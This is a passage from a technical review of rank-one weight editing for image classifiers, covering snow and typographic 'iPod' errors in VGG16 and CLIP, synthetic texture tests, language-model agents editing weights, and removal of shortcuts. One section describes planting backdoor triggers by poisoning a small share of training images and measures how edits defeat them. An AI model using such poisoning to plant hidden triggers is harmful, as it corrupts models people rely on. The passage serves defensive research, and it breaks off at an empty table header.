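It is also unclear whether the edited network treats snow as road or merely relies less on snow. Suppose the unedited network scores a scooter in snow highest for "snowmobile" and second highest for "motor scooter". Removing the evidence for snow could put "motor scooter" first, even if the network gained no evidence of a road. Both explanations predict the corrections Santurkar and colleagues observed.

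Kim and Do's work suggests that removing a concept can be enough, at least in vision transformers. They improved accuracy on the snow photographs by subtracting a direction associated with snow, without adding another in its place. For VGG16, a useful control would be an edit that maps snow to something neutral, such as a plain grey surface. If it corrected as many photographs as the snow-to-road edit, the choice of road would matter little, and an engineer would need to identify only the concept causing the errors.

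### Ignoring the word "iPod"

The second test addressed a weakness in CLIP that Goh and colleagues had discovered. If someone attaches a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an ordinary object, CLIP may classify the object as an iPod. Here Santurkar and colleagues did want to remove the written word's effect, so that the network would treat the word as a blank.

They used the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network. With a smartphone, they photographed six household objects against a plain background: a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle. They photographed each object again with the handwritten label attached, and once more with a blank piece of paper. CLIP classified all six labelled objects as iPods, but it recognised the objects correctly with the blank paper attached. This shows that the writing caused the errors, not the paper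 covering part of the object.

The exemplar had two versions. One started from the photograph of the teapot with its handwritten label, and the other from an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the typed word "iPod" pasted onto it. In both cases, covering the word with a white patch produced the clean copy. The keys came from the picture with the word and the values from the picture with the patch.

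Editing with either exemplar corrected all six errors. The can opener is stronger evidence because it is not one of the six test objects and its text was typed, while the test labels were handwritten. The teapot is one of the test objects, so the edit that used it had only five new objects to generalise to.

Fine-tuning did better here than on snow. The table shows how CLIP labeled the six objects, each with "iPod" attached, after each kind of change. For fine-tuning, the target class was "teapot".

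| Object | After editing | After global fine-tuning | After local fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | teapot | teapot | teapot |
| Mug | mug | mug | iPod |
| Flower pot | flower pot | flower pot | flower pot |
| Toilet tissue | toilet tissue | toilet tissue | iPod |
| Vase | vase | teapot | iPod |
| Wine bottle | wine bottle | wine bottle | wine bottle |

Local fine-tuning corrected three of the six errors, global fine-tuning corrected five, and editing corrected all six. On these counts alone, editing did better than global fine-tuning by only one vase. Six out of six is also limited evidence, because an edit that worked on only 61% of such objects would still get that score about one time in 20.

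The kind of error is more informative than the number of errors. After global fine-tuning, CLIP called the vase a teapot, the label it had just trained on. This fits the worry that training on a labelled example can teach a network to connect the concept with the example's class. Santurkar and colleagues also suggest that global fine-tuning may have corrected some errors by shifting the scores of whole classes. Lowering the score for "iPod" on every image would fix the mug without changing how the network handles writing, and global fine-tuning did reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods. Global fine-tuning also worked only with particular settings, whereas the edit used settings chosen in advance.

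All six photographs had plain backgrounds and the same word, so they provide little evidence about whether the edit would work in a cluttered kitchen or with a different label. Someone attacking CLIP could write "pizza" or the name of any other class instead. The edit affects keys that resemble the one for "iPod", so it would protect against "pizza" only to the extent that the layer represents the two words similarly. Mapping all writing to a blank would be a broader repair, but it would also remove useful evidence from pictures of street signs and book covers.

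Santurkar and colleagues released their code and data for both tests, so other researchers can repeat the edits with different exemplars and words.

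## Does the change carry over to classes and textures the edit never used?

The tests on real photographs involved one edit for snow and two for the word "iPod". That is too few to tell how often an edit helps classes other than the one in the exemplar, so Santurkar and colleagues also ran a much larger test on photographs they altered by computer, varying the concept, the texture and the class. Each altered photograph kept its original label, so they didn't have to collect or label new photographs.

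### How the test works

A segmentation network, which labels the object or material at each pixel, finds the concept in a photograph. Santurkar and colleagues used two. One, trained on the MS-COCO collection, recognises 182 concepts, including grass, road and sky. The other, trained on the LVIS collection, recognises 1,230, including wheels and trousers. The researchers counted a concept as present if it covered at least 100 pixels, about 0.2% of an ImageNet picture.

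A style-transfer program then redraws the marked area with the look of a sample picture, such as a close-up of wood, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. A truck with wooden-looking wheels is still a truck, so the correct label stays the same.

The edits covered eight kinds of texture: black and white, floral, fall colors, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden. Each kind had three pictures. For an edit about wooden wheels, for example, the researchers picked one of the three wood pictures at random to make the exemplars and kept the other two for testing, so the held-out textures were also wood.

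Each edit used three or ten exemplars, all from one target class. The researchers tested the edited classifiers on other images of the target class and on images of other classes that contained the same concept, using the training texture and the held-out textures in each case. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same classifiers on the same altered images, labelled with the target class.

The experiments used a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and another VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, such as hotel rooms and heliports. Before any edit, the ImageNet classifiers labelled 73.7% and 75.8% of ordinary test images correctly, and the Places classifiers about 54%.

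### Counting corrected errors

Santurkar and colleagues score a repair by the share of errors it corrects:

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

The evaluation includes only errors on altered images whose originals the classifier labelled correctly, because an edit for wooden wheels cannot be expected to fix a mistake that the wood did not cause.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 100 altered images. If an edit reduces this to 14, its score is (20 − 14)/20 = 30%, the net share of errors corrected. If fine-tuning raises it to 25, the score is (20 − 25)/20 = −25%. The score depends only on the total number of errors before and after, so an edit that corrects ten errors but causes four new ones scores the same as one that corrects six and causes none.

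A score of 20% can mean only a small gain in accuracy. If wooden wheels lower a class's accuracy from 80% to 65%, correcting 20% of the resulting errors recovers 3 of the 15 lost points.

The scale is also lopsided, because no repair can score above 100%, but one that spoiled all 100 images in the example would score −400%. A few bad cases can therefore pull an average below zero even if most repairs helped a little. When Santurkar and colleagues split VGG16's results on other classes by concept, the averages across both editing and local fine-tuning ranged from roughly −60% to 60%.

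### The target class and the others

Editing and fine-tuning both worked on new images of the target class. For the ImageNet VGG16, with concepts found by the MS-COCO network, all the methods averaged roughly 35% to 75% with the training texture and 30% to 70% with held-out textures. So an engineer who needs to repair only one class has less reason to prefer editing.

Editing also corrected some of the errors on the other classes, whereas the gains from fine-tuning did not seem to extend beyond the target class. The pattern was the same with three and ten exemplars and for all four classifiers.

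A likely reason is that every fine-tuning example has the same label, so a network fine-tuned on trucks with wooden wheels could learn to classify wooden objects as trucks. CLIP may have made this kind of mistake when it called the vase a teapot.

The next table shows the highest average that editing reached on other classes, again for concepts found by the MS-COCO network. The values are approximate because Santurkar and colleagues published these results as charts. The settings covered include some that lowered overall accuracy by up to about half a point.

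| Classifier | Other classes, training texture | Other classes, held-out textures |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 25% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 13% |
| VGG16, Places365 | 35% | 20% |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 40% | 20% |

Even the best edits did not fix most of the errors on other classes. Scores were lower with held-out textures, especially for the Places classifiers, so part of each edit was specific to one sample picture. Results on ImageNet were weaker with concepts found by the LVIS network. The ResNet-50's averages on other classes, including those for fine-tuning, ranged from about −20% to 15%.

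The test doesn't show whether an edit made with snow would help with gravel, because the held-out samples were always the same kind of texture as the training sample. Santurkar and colleagues released code that accepts a user's own texture pictures, so this would be easy to check.

A more basic worry is that the same style-transfer program made both the exemplars and the test images. If the program leaves a trace, such as slightly smeared edges, an edit could teach the classifier to ignore the trace instead of the wood, and the classifier would still do well on other classes and held-out textures. The real photographs of vehicles on snow contain no such trace, and the edit still improved accuracy on them.

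Not all later work with the snow photographs tests transfer between classes. Kim and Do gave their method reference photographs from all seven vehicle classes, so its gains don't show that a correction learned from one class would help another.

### Grass into snow

In one of the test cases, the aim was to make VGG16 treat snow as grass. The target class was English springer, a breed of dog, and the exemplars were photographs of springers on grass that the program had turned to snow. Santurkar and colleagues report what happened to the test images after each repair:

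| Outcome | Editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 32.89% | 3.12% |
| No change | 59.87% | 85.63% |
| New error | 7.24% | 11.25% |

These percentages match counts of 50, 91 and 11 out of 152 images for editing, and 5, 137 and 18 out of 160 for fine-tuning. The totals probably differ because they leave out images that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after the repair. If so, the classifier made about 141 errors before the repair. Editing reduced that number by 39, a score of about 28%, and fine-tuning increased it by 13, a score of about −9%.

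Before the edit, VGG16 mislabelled a croquet ball on snow as an acorn and a megalith (a large standing stone) as a breakwater. The edit corrected both, although neither object looks like a dog. It left a dhole, an Asian wild dog, mislabelled as a dingo. It also introduced errors, relabelling a unicycle as a mountain bike and a worm fence as a picket fence.

The two pictured images that fine-tuning corrected are both of dogs, a Scotch terrier and a miniature schnauzer. Its new errors include a croquet ball classified as a maraca. Two pictures per group are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the averages, which show that fine-tuning helped mainly on classes near the target class.

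VGG16 had already labelled four of the five pictured springer exemplars correctly on snow, and had misclassified the other as a curly-coated retriever. Images that are already labelled correctly contribute little to fine-tuning, which works by raising the score of the correct class. Editing can still use them, because the network's internal vectors for snow and grass differ even when the final labels are the same.

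### Which parts of the method matter

Santurkar and colleagues also removed or varied parts of the method to see which ones the results depended on.

When they dropped the rank-one limit and let the edit change the layer's weights freely, it corrected far fewer errors, both in the target class and in others. They suggest that the unrestricted edit overfits the few exemplars. Bau and colleagues had found the rank-one limit useful in image generators, and this result extends the finding to classifiers. It does not show that the key statistics matrix C is needed, a question Brown and colleagues examined separately with plain low-rank edits.

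Fitting the edit to the whole image also corrected more errors than fitting it only at the positions where the concept appears, probably because the unchanged parts of the image constrain the update.

Editing worked better at later layers. The researchers tried layers throughout VGG16 with ten exemplars and two of the textures, snow and graffiti, and the share of errors corrected rose steadily with depth for both the target class and other classes. Local fine-tuning also improved with depth on the target class, where the second-to-last layer was best, but its results on other classes seemed to get worse. This may be because a late layer is closer to the class scores, which makes it easier to tie a texture to one label. The researchers found the best layer by trial, though later work calculates which layer to edit.

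More exemplars improved editing on every group of test images, but they improved fine-tuning only on the target class, and less consistently. Lack of data alone doesn't seem to explain why fine-tuning failed on other classes, since ten exemplars should have begun to improve its results there. The extra images all came from the same class, so they contained no information about whether the new rule should apply to others.

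### What the selection rules leave out

These averages cover only concepts that affected at least three classes. Each concept also had to appear in at least 20% of the test images for each of those classes, and changing its texture had to lower accuracy on those images by at least 15%. For the ImageNet VGG16, the results include 17 concepts from the MS-COCO network and six from the LVIS network.

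These selection criteria make sense for comparing methods, because an edit can't recover much accuracy if little was lost, and measuring transfer between classes requires several classes. But they limit the results to strong dependencies that several classes share. If changing a concept lowers a class's accuracy by only two points, the side effects of an edit could easily outweigh the gain. The researchers also didn't test prediction rules that matter to only one class, though transfer to other classes would have no value there anyway.

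The 15% threshold can also depend on very few images. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a concept could qualify with ten images in a class, and 15% of ten is one or two errors. Averaging over several textures makes the estimate steadier, but the textures are all applied to the same photographs.

Santurkar and colleagues then removed by hand the cases where the concept was essential to recognising the class. If every dog in ImageNet is given the same furry texture, it isn't fair to expect the network to distinguish a terrier from a poodle, and an edit that maps an altered dog to a terrier shouldn't help with poodles. They therefore dropped the concepts "dog" and "bird" for classes that are particular breeds or species, and "person" for classes that are items of clothing, such as suits.

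This removes unfair test cases, but it also removes those where an edit is most likely to do harm. An edit that makes the classifier treat snow as grass, for example, still applies to pictures of skis, whether or not they count towards the score, and any damage would show up only in overall accuracy. The scores therefore measure how well an edit transfers once a person has decided where it should apply.

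#### Choosing the settings

For each pair of concept and texture, the researchers tried several layers, each with five combinations of step size and number of steps. This gave 20 versions of every edit for VGG16. They chose among these versions using 30% of the images containing the concept, altered with the training texture, and reported results on the other 70%.

The exemplars came from one class, but those validation images included others, so the choice of layer and strength depended on how well each version of the edit worked across many classes. The selection procedure therefore already used some information about transfer to other classes. An engineer with only three exemplars couldn't choose the layer and strength this way.

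This weakens the claim less for engineers who can easily make validation images, as Santurkar and colleagues did using a large labelled collection, a segmentation network and a style-transfer program. It matters more when the problem is hard to imitate by computer. The comparison with fine-tuning is fair in both cases, because the researchers chose fine-tuning's settings on the same images. The held-out textures are the stricter test because they played no part in that choice.

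The researchers also required that an edit lower overall accuracy by no more than 0.25 percentage points, and they didn't make the edit if every version exceeded that limit. The main results thus describe edits that passed this check and don't measure how much damage an unchecked edit would do. On ImageNet, 0.25 points is a net loss of 125 correct predictions out of 50,000, which could hide a serious loss in a few classes.

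### Edits written by language models

A recent benchmark measures generalisation in a narrower sense and records much larger losses. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, had language-model agents edit image classifiers. The agents could inspect activations and change any weights, but they could not train the network. Each agent received five or eight images with the labels they should have after the edit, and 64 images whose predictions should stay the same.

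Some requests were to move a concept to another class, such as moving a bird species to the other group in a classifier that sorts birds into two groups. Others were to fix a common confusion between two classes, or errors on a subgroup such as sketches. The score was the share of intended changes that appeared on unseen test images, minus the share of other images on which the edit had a side effect. On classifiers with standard training, the two main agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.63 and 0.60.

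The agents could edit anything, but their edits resembled the versions that worked best in 2021. Astra changed the final layer in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308, and Opus's changes to that layer were almost exactly rank one. This only weakly supports the earlier ablations, because an agent with no training tools and only eight edits per task has good reason to make simple changes anyway.

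The edits still differ from a concept-level rewrite in an important way. In the final layer, each row of the weight matrix W produces the score for one class. Ropinski and Kranz describe a typical edit that moves images from class y to class t as

W′ = W + β(eₜ − e_y)dᵀ

Here d is a direction along which the images to be changed differ from the others, and β sets the strength of the edit. The vectors eₜ and e_y select the rows for classes t and y. For an image with features k, the edit adds β(dᵀk) to the score for t and subtracts the same amount from the score for y.

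No other class's score changes. An edit that moves scooters in snow from "snowmobile" to "motor scooter" therefore cannot correct a school bus that the network calls a snowplow. It could help a third class only if lowering the "snowmobile" score left that class with the highest score. In this benchmark, generalisation means that an edit works on new images of the same concept or the same kind of error. Santurkar and colleagues edited an earlier point in the network, where a changed vector can affect every class's score.

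The agents achieved most of the intended effect with their first change, which lowered accuracy by up to about 10 points, and used later changes to recover part of that loss. After their final edits, accuracy on the full test sets was still 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited classifiers. The datasets and tasks are different, so the drops in accuracy are not directly comparable, but a limit of 0.25 points on the drop would evidently have ruled out many of these edits.

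Ropinski and Kranz also asked whether training could make a classifier easier to edit. In their method, each training step simulates rank-one edits to the final layer and adjusts the whole network so that such edits work on unseen images without affecting others. The average scores rose to 0.74 for Astra and 0.72 for Opus. The simulated edits did not use the concepts in the test requests, so the benefit carried over to new concepts.

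Most of the gain came from classifiers that had been hard to edit. For example, when Opus moved bird species between classes in a vision transformer, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The method requires control over training, so it doesn't help with a VGG16 that has already been trained.

### Finding rules with the same altered images

The synthetic images can also show which rules a classifier uses before anyone edits it. If accuracy on a class falls when only the grass changes, the classifier relies on grass to predict that class. In the example from Santurkar and colleagues, VGG16 recognised a croquet ball on grass but called it an acorn when the grass was replaced with snow. If the same thing happened across the class, the dependence would be a reasonable candidate for repair, since the background doesn't change what the object is.

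The procedure runs the classifier on every image of a class that contains the concept, before and after the texture change, and averages the drop in accuracy over several textures. Testing one texture sample across all the concepts and classes took less than eight hours on a single graphics card. Grouping the results by concept shows which classes depend on each concept, and grouping them by class shows which concepts matter to each class.

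This procedure partly addresses the complaint that users must know the cause of an error before they can make a concept-level edit. Santurkar and colleagues used it to find classes that often contain roads, and chose the seven classes in the snow test from among them. But it can find only concepts that the segmentation networks recognise, so it would miss a dependence on lighting or camera angle, for example.

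The rules differed between classifiers. Changing the trees lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30%, but the VGG16's by less than 5%. So an engineer cannot assume that a rule found in one network exists in another, even if both were trained on the same photographs.

The lists also contain mistakes. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the concepts that lowered VGG16's accuracy were person, banana, bird and fish. "Person" is plausible, since anglers often pose with their catch. "Banana" probably appears because the segmentation network mislabelled the fish as a banana, so the program altered the object the classifier was supposed to recognise. The list for "stove" includes a taillight and a motorcycle. Someone has to look at the altered pictures before treating an entry as one of the classifier's rules.

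Even a correct entry can have more than one explanation. Turning grass into snow may remove evidence for a croquet ball, but the added snow may also be evidence for other classes. Across concepts, graffiti and fall colors did more damage than wooden or metallic textures, which suggests that the replacement texture matters as well as the loss of the original. Averaging over textures reduces this problem, though every replacement still looks somewhat unnatural.

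*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses the same reasoning for images altered until the classifier changes its answer. If the altered feature is not part of what the class means, the new answer suggests that the classifier uses a shortcut. Ideally, each alteration changes only one concept, because otherwise nobody can tell which change affected the answer. Nearly invisible noise can also change the answer, but it does not identify a concept that the classifier relies on.

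Researchers can now generate more realistic alterations than texture changes. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) proposes a system that takes a class and a condition, such as "dog" and "on a beach", and generates matching images. The images must show the condition and still contain the object as it appears in the original dataset. Such a system can test a whole setting, such as a beach, while the 2021 program could only redraw something already in the picture.

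*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses image editors that follow written instructions, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, to test models that answer questions about pictures. In one example, the editor replaces seagulls with pigeons. These editors sometimes change other things as well, so the paper adds an automatic check. A detector and a segmentation network mark the region that should change, and an image passes only if it has changed enough inside that region and very little outside it.

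The check is necessary because an image editor can make changes the user did not request. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that even small text-guided edits can introduce such changes, because the editor relies on correlations in its training data. An editor asked to put snow under a scooter might also put the rider in a winter coat. If the classifier then predicted "snowmobile", the coat could have contributed as much as the snow, and an exemplar made from that picture would train the edited layer to ignore both.

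## Can a rewrite remove a shortcut learned in training, and which layer should be changed?

The 2021 edits helped classifiers cope with photographs unlike those they had trained on. A classifier can also learn shortcuts from the training photographs themselves. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, searched ImageNet for such cues and found, for example, cartons with a watermark in Chinese characters and stoles worn by mannequins. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.)

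Yang and colleagues use rank-one edits to remove cues of this kind. Their exemplar pairs a corrupted image, which contains the cue, with a cleansed copy that doesn't. The keys come from the corrupted image and the values from the cleansed one, so the edited layer should respond to the corrupted image as it already does to the cleansed copy.

The calculation is the same as for snow and road, but this edit has to cancel a specific response that the classifier learned in training. In their main experiments, the researchers created that response themselves by adding a logo to some of the training images. The snow edit, by contrast, was meant to extend the network's handling of ordinary roads to roads it had seldom seen in training.

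Yang and colleagues argue that this difference makes their edits safer for the rest of the network and lets them work from fewer examples.

### Can a new key lie outside the stored ones?

The span of the stored keys is the set of all vectors made by scaling the keys and adding them together. Any new key k∗ splits into a part inside the span and a residual, r, perpendicular to every stored key. Yang and colleagues prove that if r is not zero, C⁻¹k∗ also has a part outside the span. They conclude that the key statistics matrix C then cannot keep the new key separate from the old ones, so an edit for an unfamiliar concept damages what the layer already does. They argue that a network trained on the cue avoids this problem because k∗ is one of its stored keys.

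However, a new key can lie within the span of the stored keys. If the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the key (1, 1) is new, but it is their sum. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues stated the lemma too broadly in an earlier version of the argument, in *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, where they applied it to any key missing from the stored list.

VGG16's keys have 512 entries, so any 512 linearly independent keys span the whole space. The 9.8 million keys that Santurkar and colleagues used could fail to span it only if none of them had a component along some direction. This would happen, for instance, if one of the 512 entries were zero in every stored image and only snow made it positive. An engineer could check for such a direction by looking for zero eigenvalues in C, but Yang and colleagues do not report doing so. Snow is unlikely to produce such a direction, since ImageNet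 includes skis and snowplows.

Suppose the key does lie outside the span. C then has no inverse, and the proof uses (C + λI)⁻¹ instead, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This turns the residual into r/λ. But r is perpendicular to every stored key, so this part of the update doesn't change the layer's output for any of them. One could even build the whole edit from the residual:

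W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)rᵀ / ‖r‖²

This sends k∗ exactly to v∗ and doesn't change the output for any stored key. For example, if the only stored key is (1, 0) and the new key is (1, 1), then r = (0, 1), and an update along r has no effect on (1, 0). So a key outside the span of the stored keys is the easiest to redirect without disturbing them, which is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues conclude.

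The lemma does point to a risk for keys that are missing from C. If C came only from photographs without snow, it might not include a direction found in the keys for snow, and the calculation would not penalize changes along that direction. An edit could then overwrite the response to the snow around skis while the total squared change over the stored keys stayed at zero. Computing C from images that include everything the edit should leave unchanged would avoid this.

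Adding the cue's own key to the statistics doesn't help either. If C already has an inverse, adding k∗ turns C into C + k∗k∗ᵀ, and a standard identity called the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

(C + k∗k∗ᵀ)⁻¹k∗ = C⁻¹k∗ / (1 + k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The right-hand side is the old vector C⁻¹k∗ divided by a number, so the edit keeps its direction. Λ grows to compensate, and the exact update is the same with or without k∗ in the statistics. Real corrupted images would add many slightly different keys instead of copies of one, so they could still change the edit somewhat.

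Yang and colleagues also argue that a new concept requires more examples, but their reasoning doesn't establish this. They assume that the squared error in estimating the concept's key from m images is at most δ/m, where δ reflects how varied the new images are, and deduce that reducing it to ε² takes at least δ/ε² images. An upper bound on the error shows only that δ/ε² images are enough, so fewer might suffice, and the snow edit helped with only one exemplar. Still, δ may help explain why planted cues are easy to remove, since the same logo appears in every corrupted image, whereas snow varies from street to street.

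### Choosing the layer

In the 2021 experiments on VGG16, edits worked better at later layers. Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time and found that the best layer depended on the dataset and the kind of cue.

Anders and colleagues applied a different repair to VGG16 and found that the best layer depended on the shortcut. The repair worked best on the input pixels for a jigsaw pattern that looks much the same in every picture, and at a late convolutional layer for mannequin heads, which vary in position and pose. A textured concept such as snow may also need a late layer, while a fixed logo may not.

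Yang and colleagues replace the search by trial with a calculation, which they repeat as the network changes:

1. Run the corrupted image and the cleansed copy through the network and measure the difference in its output.
2. Work out how much each feature in each layer contributes to that difference.
3. Combine these contributions with the direction of the edit to get a score for each layer, and pick the layer with the highest score.
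4. Make a rank-one edit to that layer.
5. Measure the network's accuracy and the remaining difference in output. Keep the edit if the total loss of accuracy is within a fixed budget, and return to step 2 unless the difference is already small enough.

For step 2 they adapt a method called integrated gradients. Let aᵢ be the value of feature i in a layer, x̃ the corrupted image and x the cleansed one. The feature's contribution is

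Mᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)) · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the average sensitivity of the output to that feature as the image changes gradually from x̃ to x. A feature contributes a lot if the cue changes it a lot and the output depends on it strongly. In every layer the contributions add up to the whole difference in output, so the total alone cannot show which layer to edit.

Step 3 therefore multiplies the column of contributions, M, by the row of the rank-one update, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. The layer's score is the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries. Yang and colleagues present this score as an estimate of how quickly a small edit to the layer would reduce the difference in output.

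The estimate is rough. For a column times a row, the score is the length of M multiplied by the length of C⁻¹k∗, so it ignores the two vectors' directions. It also depends on the scale of the layer's inputs. Doubling every key entering a layer and halving the layer's weights would leave the network's behavior unchanged but halve the layer's score.

The better evidence for the score is a test on 12 networks. The researchers edited each candidate layer separately, ranked the results and compared the ranking with the scores. The highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in nine networks: four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s. Picking layers at random would have found the best one in about one of the 12 networks, since each ResNet-18 had 8 candidate layers, each ResNet-34 had 16 and each EfficientNet-B4 had 12. In all 12 networks, the best layer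 was among the five highest-scoring layers.

### Planted triggers

In one kind of attack, the attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to a few training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network predicts that class when the trigger appears in an image and otherwise works normally.

Yang and colleagues blended a Firefox logo at half strength into 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and into 0.1% of those in ImageNet. They relabelled the altered images as the first class in their collection and trained a ResNet-18 on each collection. The attack success rate is the share of images with the logo that the network assigns to that class.

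They compared their edits with four other repairs. Fine-tuning retrained only the last convolutional layer, and pruning switched off neurons associated with the trigger. The other two, A-ClArC and P-ClArC, come from Anders and colleagues. A-ClArC adds the cue to images of other classes, or adds its direction to their internal features, and continues training so that the cue no longer predicts one class. P-ClArC finds a direction u that separates images with the cue from images without it, then sets the features' component along u to the average for clean images, without further training.

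The table gives overall accuracy and attack success, in percent. "Chosen layers" means that the layer score determined where to edit.

| Repair | Cleansed images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
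| Pruning | 20 | 89.70 | 12.19 | 65.59 | 13.81 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97 | 6.21 | 65.42 | 8.09 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53 | 6.32 | 67.17 | 8.73 |
| Edit, last layer | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

Editing with a single pair of images almost eliminated the attack on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, within the three-point limit, and using 20 pairs reduced the drop to 0.2 points. The attack succeeded more often with every baseline, even when the baselines used 20 cleansed images.

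As with the snow edit, the count of one image excludes the data needed to compute C. Here it also excludes the labelled images needed to check the accuracy budget. The engineer must also have noticed the trigger and have a copy of the picture without it. Yang and colleagues list the need for both corrupted and cleansed samples as a limitation in the earlier version of their work.

Editing the chosen layers worked better than editing the last layer, but some of the advantage may come from making more changes rather than from the choice of layer. The chosen-layer procedure can edit several layers in turn, while the other version edits only one. The advantage was larger with a second trigger, a Phoenix logo on ImageNet, where the attack success rate was 15.24% after editing the last layer and 6.15% after editing the chosen layers.

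The edits also worked on variations of the trigger. The researchers trained a network with the logo in five positions, then edited it using one image with the logo at the bottom right. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to 6.36% at that position and to between 8.95% and 9.47% at the three others reported. Some of this transfer between positions is expected in a convolutional layer. In a similar test, an edit made with a half-strength logo reduced attack success to below 8% for logos from 30% to full strength. The network had trained on all of these variants, so the tests do not show whether an edit for one logo would stop another.

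A network can also have a low attack success rate and still mislabel the pictures, because the rate counts only predictions of the attacker's class. If the attacker chose "airplane", a network that mistook every marked dog for a cat would have a rate of zero.

### Planted shortcuts

A trigger overrides everything else in the picture, whereas a shortcut usually appears beside real evidence for the label, so the network relies on it less and it is harder for people to notice. Anders and colleagues showed the difference by adding a small grey square to CIFAR-10 images. When the square came with a false label, a standard method for detecting outliers in the network's features identified the altered images perfectly. When the square appeared only on airplanes with the correct label, the same method did barely better than guessing.

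To plant shortcuts, Yang and colleagues added the logo to half of the training images in CIFAR-10's first class and 60% of those in ImageNet's, and kept the labels correct. They then measured accuracy on that class with and without the logo. If the network ignores the logo, the two figures should match. The results for CIFAR-10, in percent, were as follows:

| Repair | Cleansed images | Overall accuracy | Class accuracy without logo | Class accuracy with logo | Gap (points) |
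|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.00 | 94.42 | 100.00 | 5.58 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 93.47 | 88.97 | 99.62 | 10.65 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.29 | 16.89 | 17.12 | 0.23 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.41 | 76.77 | 79.34 | 2.57 |
| Edit, last layer | 1 | 93.19 | 96.65 | 98.88 | 2.23 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 1 | 92.93 | 94.29 | 96.15 | 1.86 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.99 | 94.30 | 94.42 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning widened the accuracy gap between images with and without the logo because it lowered accuracy on those without it. P-ClArC nearly closed the gap, but it did so by making the network misclassify most images of the class, with or without the logo. The gap can therefore only be interpreted alongside both accuracies. Editing with 20 pairs did well on all the measures, since accuracy without the logo barely changed and accuracy with it fell to the same level.

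P-ClArC is closer to a rank-one edit than it may seem. If a linear layer with weights W follows the inserted step, one can fold the step into that layer as

W′ = W − (Wu)uᵀ

plus a constant. This is also a column times a row, but the row is u instead of C⁻¹k∗, and the update removes everything that varies along u. Any feature of an airplane that lies partly along u goes too. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a strong assumption, namely that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to u. In their own tests on ImageNet, P-ClArC hardly affected ordinary images, so the collapse on CIFAR-10 may be due to a poorly estimated direction or an unsuitable layer.

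On ImageNet, the gap was 10.41 points before repair. Editing the chosen layers reduced it to 4.17 points with one pair and 2.08 with 20, compared with 6.59 for A-ClArC. Most of these percentages match fractions of 48 images, which would make the original gap five images and the final gap one. The ImageNet result agrees with the CIFAR-10 result but adds little precision.

### Irrelevant blocks beside digits

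Yang and colleagues also tested their method on pictures that combine a handwritten digit with an irrelevant block of lines, placed at random above or below it. The design comes from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), in which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested methods for showing which pixels a network uses. They found that these methods often highlighted the block as well as the digit, and called this effect feature leakage.

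Yang and colleagues use a leakage score from *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024). The score is the size of the integrated-gradients attributions on the block, and would ideally be zero. Editing the chosen layers with one cleansed image lowered the score from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%. Fine-tuning with 20 cleansed images lowered the score to 2.929.

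This is weak evidence that the edit removed a shortcut, because the networks may not have been using one. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the block, their networks' predictions stayed the same on almost every image. They suggest that attribution maps highlight the block because the digit could have appeared there. When they always put the digit at the top, the maps no longer highlighted the block. The edit changed the attribution map. To show that it also changed the prediction rule, one would have to blank out the block before and after the edit and compare how many predictions change.

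### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The most realistic test uses photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection, in which some benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them. Anders and colleagues describe the patches in the 2019 version as colourful band-aids and note that they appear only with ordinary moles. A classifier that treats a patch as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer with a band-aid next to it.

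Yang and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 classifiers to separate benign from malignant lesions. They made the cleansed copies by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere, and used ten for each edit. Accuracies are in percent.

| Repair | Cleansed images | Overall accuracy | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
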